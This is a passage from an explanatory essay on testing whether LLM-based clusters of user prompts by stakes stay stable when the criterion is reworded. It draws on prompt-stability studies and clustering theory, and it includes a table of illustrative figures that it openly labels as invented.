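The researchers conclude that performance doesn't change much. Across all seven tasks, 12 of the 14 changes were 3 points or less. The two exceptions both came from rewording the checking instructions, which lowered one score by 8 points and raised another by 6. The rewording was mild; for instance, "When uncertain, respond with No" became "When in doubt, lean towards No". The study doesn't report how much the scores vary between repeated runs, so the 8-point drop could be due to the phrasing or to chance. As with InBedder, the score could also stay steady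 even if the rewording changed which texts share a cluster.

### Evidence from labelling

Research on labelling gives more direct evidence about methods that cluster a language model's answers to the criterion, because unstable answers usually lead to unstable clusters. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg, 2026) measured how consistently a model labels texts on 12 tasks, such as deciding whether a US senator's tweet is populist.

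The researchers tested two relevant kinds of instability separately. First they ran one prompt 30 times on the same texts, up to 500 per task. Then they used a separate paraphrasing program to produce ten versions of the prompt at each of 25 settings, from cautious to very loose. For both tests, they calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among several raters and is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. They treated each run or wording as a rater.

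Labels for most tasks were stable when the same prompt was repeated, but rewording the prompt made them less stable. On several tasks, including judging the tone of news articles, agreement varied widely or fell below 0.8, the level researchers often treat as strong agreement, even when the rewordings were fairly close to the original. Repeating one prompt would not have revealed this instability.

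Two of the weaker results had different causes:

- **Missing information.** One task was to guess whether someone voted for Biden or Trump from a profile without their party or political views. Labels were unstable even when the prompt didn't change. The weight-loss question that doesn't mention anorexia might cause similar trouble, since a model that has to guess at unstated circumstances may guess differently each time.
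- **Badly formatted answers.** Labels for what survey respondents considered the most important issue also changed a lot under rewording, and at first it looked as if finer categories made this worse. After the researchers removed answers in the wrong format, agreement rose sharply. With clusters, malformed answers could be harder to notice, because they might simply form a cluster of their own.

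The main results come from GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model. In a smaller comparison on party manifestos, GPT-4o was more stable than a small version of DeepSeek-R1, so the best models of 2026 may well do better. The method is still useful, and the whole GPT-3.5 analysis cost only about $158. A 2% sample of the texts was enough to recover the basic pattern for most datasets.

Barrie and colleagues point out that generating rewordings automatically also makes it harder to pick only the ones that give flattering results. But automatic rewordings can drift in meaning. For example, a small change in wording turns "What could go wrong for this user?" into "What is wrong with this user?" A sensible compromise is to have a program write the candidates, have people remove the ones that drift, and publish the lists from before and after the removal.

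The instructions around the criterion can matter as much as the criterion itself. In Shao and colleagues' study of consequential work, the template included a clause stating that questions without a deliverable have no clear stakes. Deleting that clause could move the parent's ibuprofen question from the bottom of the scale to near the top, even with the same definition of stakes. Removing the "nothing notable" option that Anthropic recommends could have a similar effect on the student's question. These edits change the task, so they don't count as rewordings, but a report on stability should include the full template.

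If rewording the criterion changes the clusters, a more detailed criterion may help. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) used a language model to group mathematical proofs by technique. The instructions told the model to compare features such as the theorems used and the structure of the proof, and to ignore things such as minor differences in notation and calculation. A stakes criterion could likewise tell the model to consider how likely and how severe the harm is for anyone affected, and to ignore subject, tone and urgency. The phrasing would then influence fewer of the model's choices, though nobody seems to have tested whether this makes clusters by stakes more stable.

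### Why stability is not validity

The most stable methods may be those whose clusters don't depend on the criterion. If a method always groups prompts by subject, rewording the criterion can't change the clusters, and the ARI between wordings is 1. A method that puts every prompt in one cluster is just as consistent, although the ARI formula then gives 0/0, which software usually reports as 1. In both cases, the agreement between wordings is not evidence that the clusters track stakes.

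The most stable of Miller and Alexander's three methods was doc2vec, an older way of embedding texts, with agreement of 0.91 between runs. But when 39 people reviewed samples from the clusters, they rated doc2vec's consistently worse than randomly assembled ones. The method was stable because it found much the same patterns every time, but readers could hardly see those patterns, which included the use of rare words.

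Stability is weak evidence that clusters are meaningful, for a mathematical reason. *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) examines whether algorithms that try to minimize a numerical objective, such as squared distances in k-means, find the same clusters in fresh samples of the same kind of data. For large samples, the clusters are stable if a single grouping minimizes the objective and generally unstable if several groupings tie, regardless of whether the groups mean anything.

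When all seven levels of stakes are equally common, the two middle cuts tie. Small sampling differences then decide which one is chosen, so the clusters are unstable, though either cut would be reasonable. When levels 1 and 2 are far more common than the rest, nearly every large sample leads to the cut between them. Those clusters are very stable, even though one of them mixes the most dangerous prompts with nearly trivial ones.

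Rewording a criterion moves the existing points instead of drawing new ones, but it can still change the clusters when two groupings are nearly tied. In the four-prompt example with the student, parent, hobbyist and driver, k-means groups by whichever difference is larger, subject or stakes. Suppose one wording puts different subjects 6 units apart and different stakes 7 units apart, and another wording reverses those numbers. The embeddings have barely changed, but k-means groups the prompts by stakes under the first wording and by subject under the second. If subjects are 10 units apart and stakes only 3, similarly small changes don't affect the grouping. A method that barely separates prompts by stakes can therefore produce more stable clusters than one that separates them by stakes almost as much as by subject.

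Agreement between language models doesn't solve the problem. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) used a model to judge how far 18,797 work tasks could be automated in each of 124 countries. They note that agreement across models and prompts can reflect shared errors, so they also compared the judgments with how firms and workers use technology. In one comparison, their country-specific scores predicted firms' technology use better than fixed industry scores did in 11 of 12 countries. For stakes, people's situation labels are probably the best outside check available, since records of what later happened to users are rare.

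### Reporting stability with the other results

Three results are worth reporting together: how well the clusters agree across rewordings, how much they change under a different criterion, and how many contrast pairs they separate under every wording. Repeated runs provide the baseline. These invented figures show how the results distinguish five methods, each tested with ten wordings of a stakes criterion and one topic criterion:

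| What the method does | ARI, same wording | ARI, different wordings | ARI, stakes against topic | Contrast pairs split under all ten wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows stakes | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 58% |
| Follows stakes, with a lot of noise | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 9% |
| Follows the phrasing | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 11% |
| Always groups by subject | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1% |
| Puts everything in one cluster | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

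The two methods at the bottom have the best stability scores, but they fail because switching to a topic criterion does not change their clusters and because they separate almost no contrast pairs. In real conversations, some subjects, such as medication, involve high stakes more often than others, so the ARI between stakes and topic clusters may not be near zero even for a good method.

The share of pairs separated under every wording shows how consistently a method separates the same pairs, which an average separation rate can't show. Suppose a method separates 62% of contrast pairs under each of ten wordings, so its average is 62%. The share separated under all ten is also 62% if the method separates the same pairs every time, but less than 1% if it separates a new random selection each time.

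This is a strict measure, though, and it gets stricter with each added wording. A pair that splits in 95% of runs has a 60% chance of splitting ten times in a row, even if the wording makes no difference. Using the majority result of three runs for each wording raises that chance to about 93%. The share of paraphrase pairs that split under every wording is also worth reporting. Random noise will rarely split the same paraphrase pair ten times, so if many do, the method is probably responding to some consistent feature of how users write.

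Contrast pairs that split under only some wordings are worth examining. For example, if the eviction pair splits when the criterion mentions "losing something" but not when it mentions "harm", the model may be taking "harm" to mean physical injury. The developer can then define "harm" in the criterion, have readers check the new version, and rerun the test on pairs that weren't used to revise it.
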